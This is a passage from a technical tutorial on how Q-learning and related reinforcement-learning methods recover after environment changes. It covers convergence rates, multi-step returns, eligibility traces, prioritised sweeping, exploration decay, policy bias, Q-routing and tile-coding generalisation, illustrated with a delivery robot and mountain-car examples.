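An agent that uses the plain average and γ = 0.99 will never correct this value in practice, even though the theorem guarantees convergence.

This is not a peculiarity of one contrived state. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1998), proved that with step sizes of 1/n and a discount factor above one half, the error after t samples is at most a constant times

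1 / t^(R(1 − γ))

R is the sampling frequency of the least frequently sampled state-action pair divided by that of the most frequently sampled pair. The proof splits time into rounds in which the agent updates every pair at least once. The least sampled pair determines how long a round takes, and by the end of the round the most sampled pair's step size has shrunk considerably. If the agent samples all pairs equally often, R is 1 and the exponent is the same as in the self-loop. An agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, so R is at most 0.027. With γ = 0.9, the exponent is no larger than 0.0027.

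The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so actual learning can be faster. It assumes that each sample is an independent draw from a fixed distribution over state-action pairs. Szepesvari notes that this condition fails if the agent gradually stops taking inferior actions.

Step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/n avoid the worst of the delay. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that the time to converge can grow exponentially with the effective horizon when the step size is 1/n, and gave an example in which it does. They also proved that the time grows only polynomially when the step size is 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. The second row of the table uses ω = 0.8, which gives their bound its best dependence on the horizon.

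The last row of the table goes further. With a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), most terms in the product of the self-loop's error factors cancel, which leaves

(1 + (1 − γ)N) / (1 + (1 − γ)(N + k))

With this step size, the loop recovers about as quickly as a plain average does without bootstrapping, but its estimates are noisier because the step size shrinks more slowly than 1/n. After 1,000 visits with γ = 0.99, it is still 1/11, whereas 1/n has fallen to 1/1,000. As with a plain average, more experience before the change still makes recovery slower.

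### How many samples Q-learning needs

The self-loop has no randomness. Real rewards and transitions do, and then the agent also needs enough samples to average out the noise. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how this requirement grows with the horizon. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. To get every Q-value within ε of the truth, Q-learning then needs a number of samples on the order of

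|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The best earlier proof had a fifth power of the horizon in place of the fourth. Simulations in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) had pointed to a fourth power on one hard problem. Li and colleagues proved that no better analysis can lower it, by constructing a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning really does need that many rounds.

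When each state has only one action, Q-learning has no maximum to take and becomes plain temporal-difference prediction. Li and colleagues showed that the fourth power then drops to the third power, which is the best any method can achieve. They trace the extra factor to overestimation caused by the maximum. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then compute the values from them reach the third power even with many actions.

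Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples Q-learning needs by 10,000, and the number a model-based method needs by 1,000. These factors somewhat overstate the added difficulty, because they assume the same absolute accuracy even though the largest possible value rises from 10 to 100. For the same relative accuracy, the factors are 100 and 10.

This scaling is a reasonable guide to recovery after a single change, because an agent with a constant step size then faces an ordinary learning problem with stale starting values. But these are worst-case results about the accuracy of every value, and an agent only has to rank its actions correctly. Devraj and Meyn make a similar objection in *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, arguing that known bounds grow without limit as γ nears 1 because they concern the value function. They propose algorithms whose sample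 requirement stays bounded for all discount factors.

In the loop, the values of X and Y are both too high by about the same amount. An error that all actions share does not change their ranking, but quitting does not share this one, so the agent loses reward. If every action led back into the same loop, the agent could behave well even with values that stayed wrong for years.

### Multi-step returns

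One way to speed up the corridor is to let each update look further ahead. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards before it bootstraps:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (the Q-value n steps later)

Sutton and Barto illustrate the effect in a grid world where all values start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward. After one successful episode, one-step Sarsa has raised the value of only the last action, while ten-step Sarsa has raised the values of the last ten.

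In our corridor, an update with five-step returns carries the change back five squares at a time, so square 10 is two jumps from the dock and needs 17 passes to absorb half of the change. With ten-step returns, it is one jump away and needs seven passes. Ten-step returns also help in the loop between X and Y, because a stale value enters the target with a weight of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 instead of 0.99. The agent therefore needs 73 updates of each value instead of about 660.

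These gains have drawbacks. The agent cannot update a value until n steps have passed or the episode has ended. A sum of ten random rewards is also noisier than a single reward, which may force the agent to use a smaller step size.

The biggest difficulty in using multi-step returns with Q-learning is exploration. Q-learning's values assume that the agent acts optimally after the first action, but a ten-step return also depends on the nine actions that follow. If the agent drove into a wall at random on the third move, the return is a poor estimate of what the greedy policy would earn. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies the update by the probability that the greedy policy would take those later actions, divided by the probability that the agent would take them. A single action that the greedy policy would never take makes this ratio zero, and the update with it.

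With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of nine greedy actions in a row is 0.925⁹, or about 50%. With importance sampling, the agent would discard about half of its ten-step returns and give the rest about twice their normal weight. Sutton and Barto warn that this makes updates highly variable, which forces small step sizes and slow learning. They also describe an alternative called tree backup, which uses the agent's current estimates for the actions it did not take. When the policy being learned is greedy, tree backup adds up rewards until the first exploratory action and then bootstraps from the best Q-value in that state.

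### Eligibility traces

With eligibility traces, the agent gets a similar result without waiting n steps. It keeps an extra number, the trace, for each state-action pair. A visit to a pair sets its trace to 1, and every later step multiplies the trace by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent corrects the value of every pair by α times the TD error times the pair's trace.

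With λ = 0, only the latest pair has a trace, which gives ordinary one-step learning. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, the trace of square 10 is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 when the robot reaches the dock. That square's value therefore moves by 3.9% of the change on the first pass, whereas with one-step updates it would not move until the tenth. Over a whole pass, traces have the same effect here as a weighted mixture of n-step returns of all lengths.

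| Method, with α = 0.1 | Passes before the corridor entrance absorbs half the change |
|---|---|
| One-step updates | 97 |
| Two-step returns | 47 |
| Five-step returns | 17 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9 | 15 |
| Ten-step returns, or traces with λ = 1 | 7 |

Exploration causes the same problem for traces. Watkins's Q(λ), the original combination of traces with Q-learning, sets all traces to zero whenever the agent takes an exploratory action, because the rewards that follow may differ from what the greedy policy would have earned and so must not be credited to earlier choices. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes an exploratory action about every 13 moves on average, so it will often take one in a long corridor. With ε = 0.3, it takes one about every four or five moves, which makes the traces shorter.

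This is a particular problem after a change, because whether an action counts as greedy depends on the current Q-values, which may be stale. If the robot happens to find a new route while its old values still favour other actions along the way, every step of that route counts as exploratory, and Q(λ) cuts the traces each time. Information about the new route then moves back only one state per pass, just as it does without traces. An agent can learn faster by leaving its traces uncut, but its exploration will then affect values that are supposed to describe optimal behaviour.

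### Prioritised sweeping

All the methods described so far need the robot to drive down the corridor again. Prioritised sweeping instead works in memory, updating values backwards from the change. It needs a model, which in a deterministic environment can be a record of the reward and next state that followed each action.

In Sutton and Barto's description, the agent records the result of each real move and computes the TD error. If the error is larger than a threshold, the agent adds the state-action pair to a queue, with the largest errors first. It takes the first pair from the queue and updates it using the model. It then looks up every action that leads into the updated state, recomputes their errors, and adds those that exceed the threshold to the queue. It repeats this until the queue is empty or it reaches the limit on updates per move.

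The corridor is deterministic, so the agent can safely use α = 1 for these updates. The robot docks once, finds that the reward has gone, and updates square 1. This moves square 2 to the head of the queue, updating square 2 moves square 3 there, and so on. Ten updates correct the whole corridor before the robot's next trip, if the limit on updates per move allows that many.

In simulated mazes with 47 to about 6,000 states, Sutton and Barto report that prioritised sweeping often found the best route 5 to 10 times faster than planning with randomly chosen updates. Both methods made at most five updates per move. Prioritised sweeping also found the shortest way to move a rod around obstacles, a harder problem with four actions and 14,400 potential states, which Sutton and Barto think is probably too large for unprioritised methods. These tests measured learning in a fixed environment, not recovery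 after a change, but prioritised sweeping searches backward in the same way in both cases.

Multi-step returns are unlikely to match planning. According to the solution to an exercise in Sutton and Barto, a multi-step method makes only k updates in an episode of k moves, whereas an agent that plans with n updates per move makes kn.

This takes extra memory and computation. The agent has to store the model and look up the predecessors of any state. If actions have random outcomes, prioritised sweeping averages over every possible next state, including very unlikely ones, so an action with 100 possible outcomes takes about 100 times as much work to update as one with a single outcome. The sweep can only spread changes that the robot has already met, so everything else in the model may be as out of date as the Q-values.

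The threshold can also keep an agent stuck in a loop. In the example with X and Y, the first TD error is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, although the values are wrong by about 5. If the threshold is 0.2, neither pair ever joins the queue, and an agent that learns only through the queue will go back and forth forever. With α = 1, the threshold has to be under 0.1 for the sweep to start. After that, each error is about 2% of the value being updated, which is still just over 0.1 when the values pass 5, so the sweep does not stall. The agent still needs about 70 updates, but it can now make them in memory without making a move for each one.

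## Why does the agent fail to notice that a neglected action has improved?

Q-learning corrects an action's value only when the agent takes that action. If an action it has stopped taking gets better, the agent can find out only by exploring.

Suppose the robot has four chargers. A gives a reward of 10, B gives 8, and C and D give 6. The robot has learned these values correctly and uses α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. It therefore chooses A on 92.5% of its visits and each of the others on 2.5%, or one visit in 40.

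If A's reward drops from 10 to 6, A's value falls below 8 after 7 updates, which take about 8 visits, and the robot loses 14 units of reward. If B's reward instead rises from 8 to 12, B's value also needs 7 updates to climb above 10, but they take about 280 visits. The robot misses out on 2 units of reward on nearly every one of those visits, for a total of more than 500 units. It takes 37 times as long to respond to the improvement as to an equally large drop.

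The robot takes even longer to notice a small improvement. If B's reward rises only to 10.1, B's estimated value needs 29 updates to pass 10, which takes about 1,160 visits, although the robot loses only 0.1 reward per visit in the meantime. These visit counts are averages, and the actual counts vary a lot by chance. The robot has an 8% chance of not trying B at all in the first 100 visits.

The wait is much longer when the improvement lies several moves away. Suppose the robot has learned the correct values for the closed short corridor, and somebody then removes the pallets. To reach the dock that way, the robot has to enter the corridor, move on to B (here the last square before the dock), and drive forward from there. On each of these squares the greedy action leads towards the long route, so with four actions the robot makes each required move with a probability of 2.5%. The chance of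 all three in a row is 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000, so a robot that passes the junction 50 times a day would need about three and a half years to get through once. Even then its behaviour would not change, because the first success raises the value of driving forward from 4.78 to only 5.30, and backing out is worth 5.31.

### Exploration that fades out

Many designers lower ε during training. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which ε starts near 1 and falls, for example from 0.95 to 0.05, by the same amount each episode. This makes sense in a fixed environment. In simulations in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025), a smaller ε slowed learning but gave a better final policy. With no exploration, Q-learning did not converge.

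After a change, the agent's ability to notice an improvement depends on how far ε has already fallen.

| ε when an action improves | Visits per try of that action | Visits for 7 updates | Visits for 29 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 29 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 280 | 1,160 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 560 | 2,320 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 2,800 | 11,600 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

The agent will therefore recover much faster from a change early in training than from the same change a year later.

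Exploration can nearly stop even if ε never reaches zero. If ε is 1/n at the nth visit to a state, the agent tries every action infinitely often, as the convergence theorem requires. But with four actions, it tries a neglected one only about ¼ ln((N + k)/N) times between visit N and visit N + k. For the agent to try it seven times, the total number of visits must grow by a factor of e²⁸, which is more than a trillion.

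### The policy bias

Abdallah and Kaisers use "policy bias" to mean that how quickly an agent learns an action's value depends on how often it chooses that action. They treat this as separate from the question of how much to explore, because changing the exploration policy does not remove the dependence.

Abdallah and Kaisers measured the bias on a problem with two actions, which gave rewards of −1 and 1. The agent chose between them with fixed probabilities for 1,000 steps. The researchers compared its Q-values with those of an ideal learner, which updates both actions at every step using the reward each would have given. With α = 0.01, the gap was smallest when the agent chose both actions equally often, and it grew rapidly as the probabilities became more unequal. Raising α to 0.02 or 0.04 did not close the gap across the range of policies.

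On average, each step removes a share απ of an action's error, where α is the step size and π is the probability of taking that action. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, then with α = 0.01 the shares are 0.9% and 0.1%. The ideal learner removes 1% from both. With α = 0.04 the shares become 3.6% and 0.4%, so the estimate for the neglected action still changes too slowly, while the estimate for the favoured one changes more than three times too fast. The ratio between the shares equals the ratio between the two probabilities, whatever the step size. In the charger example, even with α = 1 the robot would wait 40 visits on average before trying B.

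*Addressing the Policy-bias of Q-learning by Repeating Updates* (2013), an earlier version of the same work, points out that the bias can also make an agent less likely to take the best action after a change. This happened to the robot when the dock's reward fell from 10 to 5.

Abdallah and Kaisers found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. They let two Q-learning agents play it repeatedly, so each agent's environment changed as the other learned. When the starting values were near 0, the agents moved towards mutual cooperation. The favoured action received nearly all the updates, which raised its value and made the agents favour it even more. Making α up to 100 times larger changed the size of the steps but not their general direction.

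### Making rare samples count for more

Abdallah and Kaisers's remedy, Repeated Update Q-learning, repeats each update 1/π times. In practice, the agent makes a single update with the step size

1 − (1 − α)^(1/π)

which has nearly the same effect when α is small. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.025, this is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.985. If B improves to 12, the robot's first try raises B's value from 8 to 11.94, so it switches after about 40 visits instead of 280.

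The drawback is that a single noisy sample almost replaces the old estimate. Suppose B still gives 8 on average but gives 12 once. The robot will switch to B. Because it now takes B often, the step size for B drops to 0.108, and B's estimated value takes about six more updates to fall back below 10. The robot loses about 12 units of reward by switching.

An earlier remedy, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, divides the step size α by π. Because α/π can exceed 1, the method caps the step size once π falls below a threshold β. The table below applies the settings from Abdallah and Kaisers's two-action test (α = 0.01 and β = 0.1) to the robot's choice probabilities.

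| Method | Step size for the greedy action | Step size for a neglected action | Share of the neglected action's error removed per visit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.025% |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.25% |
| Repeated Update Q-learning | 0.011 | 0.33 | 0.83% |
| Ideal learner | 0.010 | 0.010, at every visit | 1% |

Abdallah and Kaisers then tested the methods in simulated worlds that changed at regular intervals. In the simplest, two actions had mean rewards of 0 and 1 and swapped places every 250 or 500 steps. Rare, extreme noise affected both rewards. The better action usually gave about 2 but gave −100 once in a hundred times, while the worse action usually gave about −1 and occasionally gave 100. The other worlds were a taxi that had to carry passengers between four stations, which periodically changed places, and a minefield with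 a moving goal. In the noisy versions, 1% of drop-offs, pick-ups or arrivals at the goal failed and brought a large penalty. The last column shows Dyna-Q, which makes extra updates from remembered transitions.

| Simulated world | Steps between changes | Q-learning | Frequency-adjusted | Repeated Update | Dyna-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, noisy | 500 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | not tested |
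| Two actions, noisy | 250 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Taxi, no noise | 300,000 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| Taxi, noisy | 300,000 | −1.46 | −0.94 | −0.70 | −0.79 |
| Taxi, noisy | 600,000 | −1.31 | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Minefield, no noise | 250,000 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Minefield, noisy | 250,000 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The numbers are mean rewards per step. Repeated Update Q-learning did best in most of the noisy, changing worlds. Abdallah and Kaisers describe it as the best method in the noisy taxi world, but Dyna-Q scored slightly higher there when the stations moved every 600,000 steps.

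Abdallah and Kaisers' remedy loses most of its advantage when there is no noise. In the noise-free two-action problem, all the methods did best with α = 1, which makes them identical. In the larger worlds without noise, Dyna-Q did best whenever the environment changed. When the two-action problem was noisy but never changed, Q-learning with a well-chosen step size did as well as the others. Abdallah and Kaisers accept that Q-learning may do better than their method in fixed environments with random outcomes, because their method gives rarely chosen actions larger steps.

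The step size still matters a great deal. With α = 0.1, a single penalty of 100 lowers the better action's value from 1 to −9.1. Because the agents chose actions with probabilities that depended on their Q-values, they would then almost never have tried that action again. In the version that swapped every 500 steps, all three methods earned 0.37, less than the 0.5 they would have earned by choosing at random. The table lists results for each method at its best settings, which an operator would not know in advance. It reports average reward, not time to re-adapt.

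Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, object that Repeated Update Q-learning keeps only one set of Q-values and cannot detect a change, so it overwrites the old policy each time the environment changes. More basically, Repeated Update Q-learning does not make the agent explore more often. Other methods address neglected actions directly. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions the agent has not tried for a long time, and *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) proposes a way to forget old values.

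### Routers that never went back

A computer network gives a clear example of the difference between noticing losses and noticing improvements. Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, used Q-learning to decide where each node of a simulated network should send its packets. Every node x stores an estimate Q(d, y) of how long a packet will take to reach destination d if x sends it to neighbour y. These are delivery times, so lower is better. After x sends a packet, y returns its own lowest estimate t for the rest of the trip, and x makes the update

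Q(d, y) ← Q(d, y) + η (q + s + t − Q(d, y))

Here q is the time the packet waited at x, s is the transmission time, and η is the step size, usually 0.5. Nodes always choose the neighbour with the lowest estimate and never explore.

On an irregular grid of 36 nodes, the Q-routing method handled much more traffic than a fixed shortest-path policy. When Boyan and Littman disconnected links or raised the load, the nodes quickly found other routes. When they lowered the load again, adaptation was "much slower", and the nodes never returned to the best routes.

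Suppose a direct route takes 4 time units and a detour takes 7. Congestion raises the direct route's time to 12. With η = 0.5, one packet raises the node's estimate for the direct route from 4 to 8, and the node switches to the detour. The congestion then clears and the direct route takes 4 again, but its estimate stays at 8 because the node no longer sends anything that way. The node will keep using the detour until its estimate for the detour rises above 8.

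Random exploration works poorly in packet routing because packets sent the wrong way lengthen the queues for everyone else, which changes the delivery times that the nodes are learning. Boyan and Littman instead tried "full echo", in which a node requests current estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. Like the ideal learner, the node updates its estimate for every neighbour, without having to send packets to all of them. At low load, full echo matched the shortest paths. At high load, it did worse than plain Q-routing, whose slow correction of neglected routes had kept the network stable. Under full echo, the nodes kept switching most of their traffic back and forth between two bottlenecks.

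Choi and Yeung, in *Predictive Q-Routing*, called the failure to return to good routes the hysteresis problem and proposed a way to decide when a neglected route is worth another try. For each route, a node also stores the best estimate it has ever had, the time of the last update, and a recovery rate, which is an estimate of how fast the delivery time falls while the node leaves the route alone. The node then chooses the route with the lowest predicted time:

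predicted time = max(last estimate + recovery rate × time since the last update, best estimate so far)

The recovery rate is never positive, so the prediction for an unused route falls until it reaches the best estimate so far or the node tries the route again. Choi and Yeung set the step size for delivery times to 1, so the direct route's estimate in the example would jump to 12. If the route's recovery rate is −0.1, the prediction drops below the detour's 7 after 50 time units, and the node sends a packet to test the direct route. If the packet takes 4, the node goes back to that route. If it takes 13, the node multiplies the recovery rate by 0.9 and waits about 67 time units before the next test, so a route that stays congested receives few test packets.

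In one simulation of a 15-node network, Choi and Yeung stopped one of three senders after step 200, which freed the shortest path. Q-routing kept its old routes, while Predictive Q-routing started using the best ones. On the 36-node grid, Predictive Q-routing also adapted faster when the load fell after step 1,000. Under sustained high load, the two methods performed about the same. Choi and Yeung plot delivery time but give no recovery times, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

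Their method is designed for routes that get worse and then recover. The prediction can never fall below the best time the node has recorded. If the direct route had always taken 8 and an upgrade cut that to 4, the node would still predict at least 8 and keep using the detour at 7. Charger B's improvement from a steady 8 to 12 is also better than anything recorded before, so this method would miss it too.

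### The price of exploring forever

With the original rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 6, a random pick earns the robot an average of 2.5 units less than the best action, so with ε = 0.1 it loses 0.25 units per visit, or 2.5% of the possible reward. The next table compares that loss over 100,000 visits with the reward lost after a single improvement in B from 8 to 12. For simplicity, it leaves the loss from exploration unchanged after B improves.

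| ε | Reward lost to exploration | Visits before the robot switches to B | Reward lost to the delay | Total with one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 280 | 520 | 25,520 |
| 0.015 | 3,750 | 1,867 | 3,690 | 7,440 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 5,560 | 8,060 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 28,000 | 55,960 | 56,210 |

The setting with the fastest recovery, ε = 0.1, loses more than three times as much reward as the best one. For small ε, the total loss over T visits is roughly 2.5εT + 56/ε. This loss is smallest when ε is √(22.4/T), and the minimum grows with the square root of T. With 10 million visits and only one improvement, the best ε would be about 0.0015. But to choose ε this way, the designer has to know roughly how often improvements happen. The calculation also assumes that a wrong action loses only a few units of reward, which was not true in the cliff simulation.

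An agent can explore more efficiently than by picking actions at random. UCB-1, a method for choosing among actions when there are no states to learn about, adds an uncertainty margin to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The margin is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried. Garivier and Moulines (2008) tested UCB-1 on three actions over 10,000 steps in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. The best action initially paid off half the time. At step 3,000, another action's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9, and UCB-1 responded very quickly because its margin for that action was still wide. At step 5,000, the rate dropped back to 0.4, and UCB-1 took very long to return to the original action.

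UCB-1 was slow to detect the drop in reward because it averages all past rewards. An action tried about 2,000 times at a success rate of 0.9 needs about 8,000 more tries at 0.4 before its average falls to 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained.

Garivier and Moulines also proved that an agent cannot keep its losses very low both when nothing changes and when a neglected action improves. The product of its expected loss over T steps in a fixed environment and its expected loss when a neglected action becomes the best for a while at an unknown time is at least T, apart from a constant that depends on the rewards. This holds if the agent tries the neglected action at least occasionally but not very often. Over a million steps, an agent that loses only about 14 units in a fixed environment, as UCB-1 roughly does if we ignore constants, must lose on the order of 72,000 in the changing one. The larger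 of the two losses is always at least on the order of √T, or 1,000 here. If the rewards can drift as well as jump, *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) puts the unavoidable loss on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000 over the same million steps.

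## How does a function approximator generalise across continuous inputs?

So far, every Q-value has had its own entry in a table, which works for floor squares, but many controllers read continuous measurements. Suppose the delivery robot's best action depends on two position coordinates, its heading, speed, load and battery charge. The simplest way to fit these into a table is discretisation, which divides each input into bins. With 50 bins per input, the table has 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, cells for each action. At ten updates per second, the robot would need about 50 years to update each of those cells once. It will never visit most of them, but after its environment changes it has to relearn each cell it does use separately, because correcting one cell doesn't change the values in neighbouring cells.

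With only five bins per input, the table shrinks to 15,625 cells per action, but the robot can't distinguish positions within the same fifth of the building. A function approximator avoids this trade-off by computing Q-values from a limited number of adjustable weights. Similar inputs share weights, so an update at one input also changes the estimates at others.

### Tile coding, step by step

In this example, the only input is the robot's position along a corridor. Tile coding covers the corridor with several grids, called tilings, each shifted slightly from the last. Here there are eight tilings with tiles 8 cm wide, and each shift is 1 cm. Every tile has a weight. To find the value of a position, the agent adds up the weights of the eight tiles that contain it, one from each tiling. To learn, it computes the TD error as before and changes all eight weights by the same amount.

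Suppose the eight weights are 1.25 each, so the value is 10, and the TD error is −8. The designer wants the value to move by a tenth of the error, so each weight gets a step size of 0.1/8. Each weight then falls by 0.1, and the value falls by 0.8 to 9.2. A position 2 cm away shares six of the eight tiles, so its value falls by 0.6, which is 75% of the correction. A position 8 cm away shares no tiles, so its value doesn't change.

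With two inputs the tiles are rectangles, and with more they are boxes. Sutton and Barto recommend that the number of tilings be a power of two and at least four times the number of inputs, which means 32 tilings for the robot's six inputs. With eight tiles along each input, the agent needs about 8.4 million weights per action, while the table has about 1,900 times as many cells. The agent can still distinguish values 1/256 of an input's range apart, a finer resolution than 50 bins give, but it can no longer set every combination's value independently.

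### The rule for how far an update spreads

A linear approximator describes each state s by a list of numbers x(s), called features, and computes the value as a weighted sum, w · x(s). In tile coding, a feature is 1 if the state lies in that tile and 0 otherwise. An update at s changes the weights by α × TD error × x(s), so the value at another state s′ changes by

α × TD error × x(s) · x(s′)

The dot product x(s) · x(s′) multiplies the two feature lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In tile coding, it counts the shared tiles. A table also follows this rule. Each table entry is its own feature, so the dot product for two different entries is 0, and updating one doesn't change the other.

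Radial basis functions replace the sharp edges of tiles with smooth bumps. Each feature has a centre c and a width σ, and its value at s is

exp(−(distance from s to c)² / 2σ²)

If the centres of the radial basis functions are closely and evenly spaced, a state at distance σ from the updated one receives 78% of the correction, one at 2σ receives 37%, and one at 4σ receives 2%. The value function is smooth, but Sutton and Barto say the smoothness rarely matters in practice. Radial basis functions also take more computation than tile coding and often perform worse with more than two inputs.

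A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units and learns its own features by adjusting the weights between them. For small steps, the same rule holds approximately, with gradients in place of features. A gradient lists the rate at which the output changes with each weight. But these gradients change as the network learns. One common type of unit outputs 0 unless its weighted input exceeds a threshold. An update at s affects s′ through the weights of such a unit only if the unit is active at both. If learning shifts the threshold so that the unit turns off at s′, updates at s no longer affect s′ through those weights. A designer using tiles can work out in advance how far a correction will spread, but one using a network would have to keep measuring it.

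### A weaker engine and a patch of mud

In the mountain-car task, a standard simulation, a car has to reach the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine. It can only get there by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. At each step,

velocity ← velocity + 0.001 × throttle − 0.0025 cos(3 × position)

position ← position + velocity

The throttle is −1, 0 or 1. Positions run from −1.2 to the goal at 0.5, and every step gives a reward of −1, so without discounting a state's value is minus the number of steps to the goal. Sutton and Barto use eight tilings, and each tile covers an eighth of the position range and an eighth of the velocity range.

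Weakening the engine by a fifth, from 0.001 to 0.0008, changes where a stationary car must start to reach the goal at full throttle. An energy calculation shows that this position moves from about −0.85 to about −0.93. The best action changes in only part of the state space, but most states are now more steps from the goal, so most of the stale values are too high.

Broad generalisation greatly reduces the number of updates needed. A table with the same resolution as the tiles would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells per action. Each tile covers 64 of these cells, so one update does as much correcting in total as 64 updates to the table. If every value for an action were too high by the same amount, the targets were already correct, and updates were spread evenly, the table would need about 28,000 updates to halve the errors with α = 0.1, and tile coding would need about 440 (ignoring the edges).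 The actual reduction is smaller because the errors are not equal and the targets are out of date. Sutton and Barto give each action its own tiles, so the agent still has to explore to correct the values of actions it has neglected.

That wait may be shorter than usual here. When Sutton and Barto started all values at 0, which is too high everywhere in this task, the car explored widely even with ε = 0, because every state it visited soon looked worse than those it had not visited. If the engine weakens, the old values will be too high and should have a similar effect. After an engine upgrade, they would be too low and would not encourage this exploration.

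A small local change is harder to learn. Suppose the engine stays the same, but a patch of mud one cell wide appears high on the left slope. A car in the mud needs eight extra steps to get out. A car two cells to the right, moving right at the same speed, is already past the mud, so its old value is still correct. But the two states share six of their eight tiles, so updating the first state's value also changes the second's.

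If the agent updated only the state in the mud, the other state's value would end up 6 too low. In the table below, the agent instead updates both states equally often, with α = 0.1 and correct targets.

| Error after the change | Updates of each state to halve the largest initial error: table | Tile coding | Updates to get below 5%: table | Tile coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values 8 too high (weaker engine) | 7 | 4 | 29 | 16 |
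| Only the value in the mud 8 too high | 7 | 9 | 29 | 91 |

With the weaker engine, every update at one state also improves the estimate at the other, whereas with the mud the updates work against each other. After about 12 updates at each state, the value that was right to begin with is 2.6 too low. Researchers call this damage interference. Bootstrapping can then spread the error to states that neither share tiles with the mud nor lead into it.

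### Wide tiles learn the outline first

The table suggests that wide tiles correct a general shift quickly and a difference between neighbours slowly. Sutton and Barto show this in a simulation of learning a one-dimensional function that steps up once and then back down. They trained about 50 narrow, medium or broad features on randomly placed examples. After 10 examples, the three approximations looked very different, with a broad hump from the broad features and a bumpy line from the narrow ones. After 10,240 examples, they were nearly the same.

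Wide tiles can still represent fine distinctions if many tilings overlap. Moving one cell to the side replaces only one of the eight active tiles, but the old and new tiles can have different weights, so the two cells can have different values. The number of features therefore limits the final accuracy more than their width does. In a second simulation, on a random walk over 1,000 states, Sutton and Barto compared a single tiling with 50 overlapping ones, all with tiles 200 states wide. The single tiling always gave all 200 states in a tile the same value, and its error stayed higher.

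But wider tiles slow the learning of fine differences. With tiles eight cells wide, neighbouring cells share seven of eight tiles, and halving an error in the difference between them takes 56 updates of each. With two tilings of tiles two cells wide, it takes 14, and with a table it takes 7. A designer should therefore use wider tiles when expecting changes that affect the whole system than when expecting local faults. Since one set of tiles can't suit both, Sutton and Barto suggest mixing tilings of different shapes.

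### Why some errors shrink slowly

We can extend this reasoning to any linear approximator that learns by one-step TD updates. For a fixed policy, the average update is

w ← w + α (b − Aw)

where b is the average of the reward times x(s), and A is the average of the matrix x(s)(x(s) − γx(s′))ᵀ, with s′ now the next state. Learning stops on average when Aw = b. If e is the distance of the weights from that solution, each update turns e into (I − αA)e.

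An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector shrinks independently of the rest, and after n updates the share left is

(1 − αλ)ⁿ

For a single state that leads back to itself, A is just 1 − γ, which gives the factor of 1 − α(1 − γ) from the self-loop. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the error rotates as it shrinks.)

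We can split any pair of errors at two states into a shared part and a difference. The next table shows how much of each part disappears when the agent updates both states once, with α = 0.1. In the last two rows, the states lead to each other, as X and Y did earlier.

| | Shared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Table, correct targets | 10% | 10% |
| Tile coding (6 of 8 tiles shared), correct targets | 17.5% | 2.5% |
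| Table, loop with γ = 0.99 | 0.1% | 19.9% |
| Tile coding, loop with γ = 0.99 | 0.175% | 5.0% |

Generalisation makes the shared error shrink 1.75 times as fast, with or without a loop. In the loop, halving this error takes 396 updates of each state instead of 693, which is still very slow. Sharing tiles spreads a correction further, but the agent still calculates it from a stale target.

Least-squares TD (LSTD) can remove the slow components altogether by keeping running estimates of A and b and solving for the weights directly. Sutton and Barto call it the most data-efficient form of linear one-step TD. Its computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights, so it is infeasible with 8.4 million weights. It also gives old samples as much weight as new ones. If only the rewards change and the distribution of transitions stays the same, about N/(N + k) of the error remains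 in the weights after N old samples and k new ones. This is the same share as for a plain average without bootstrapping, and it holds even in a loop. An agent that uses LSTD in a changing environment therefore still needs some way to discard old data.

### Which changes match the features?

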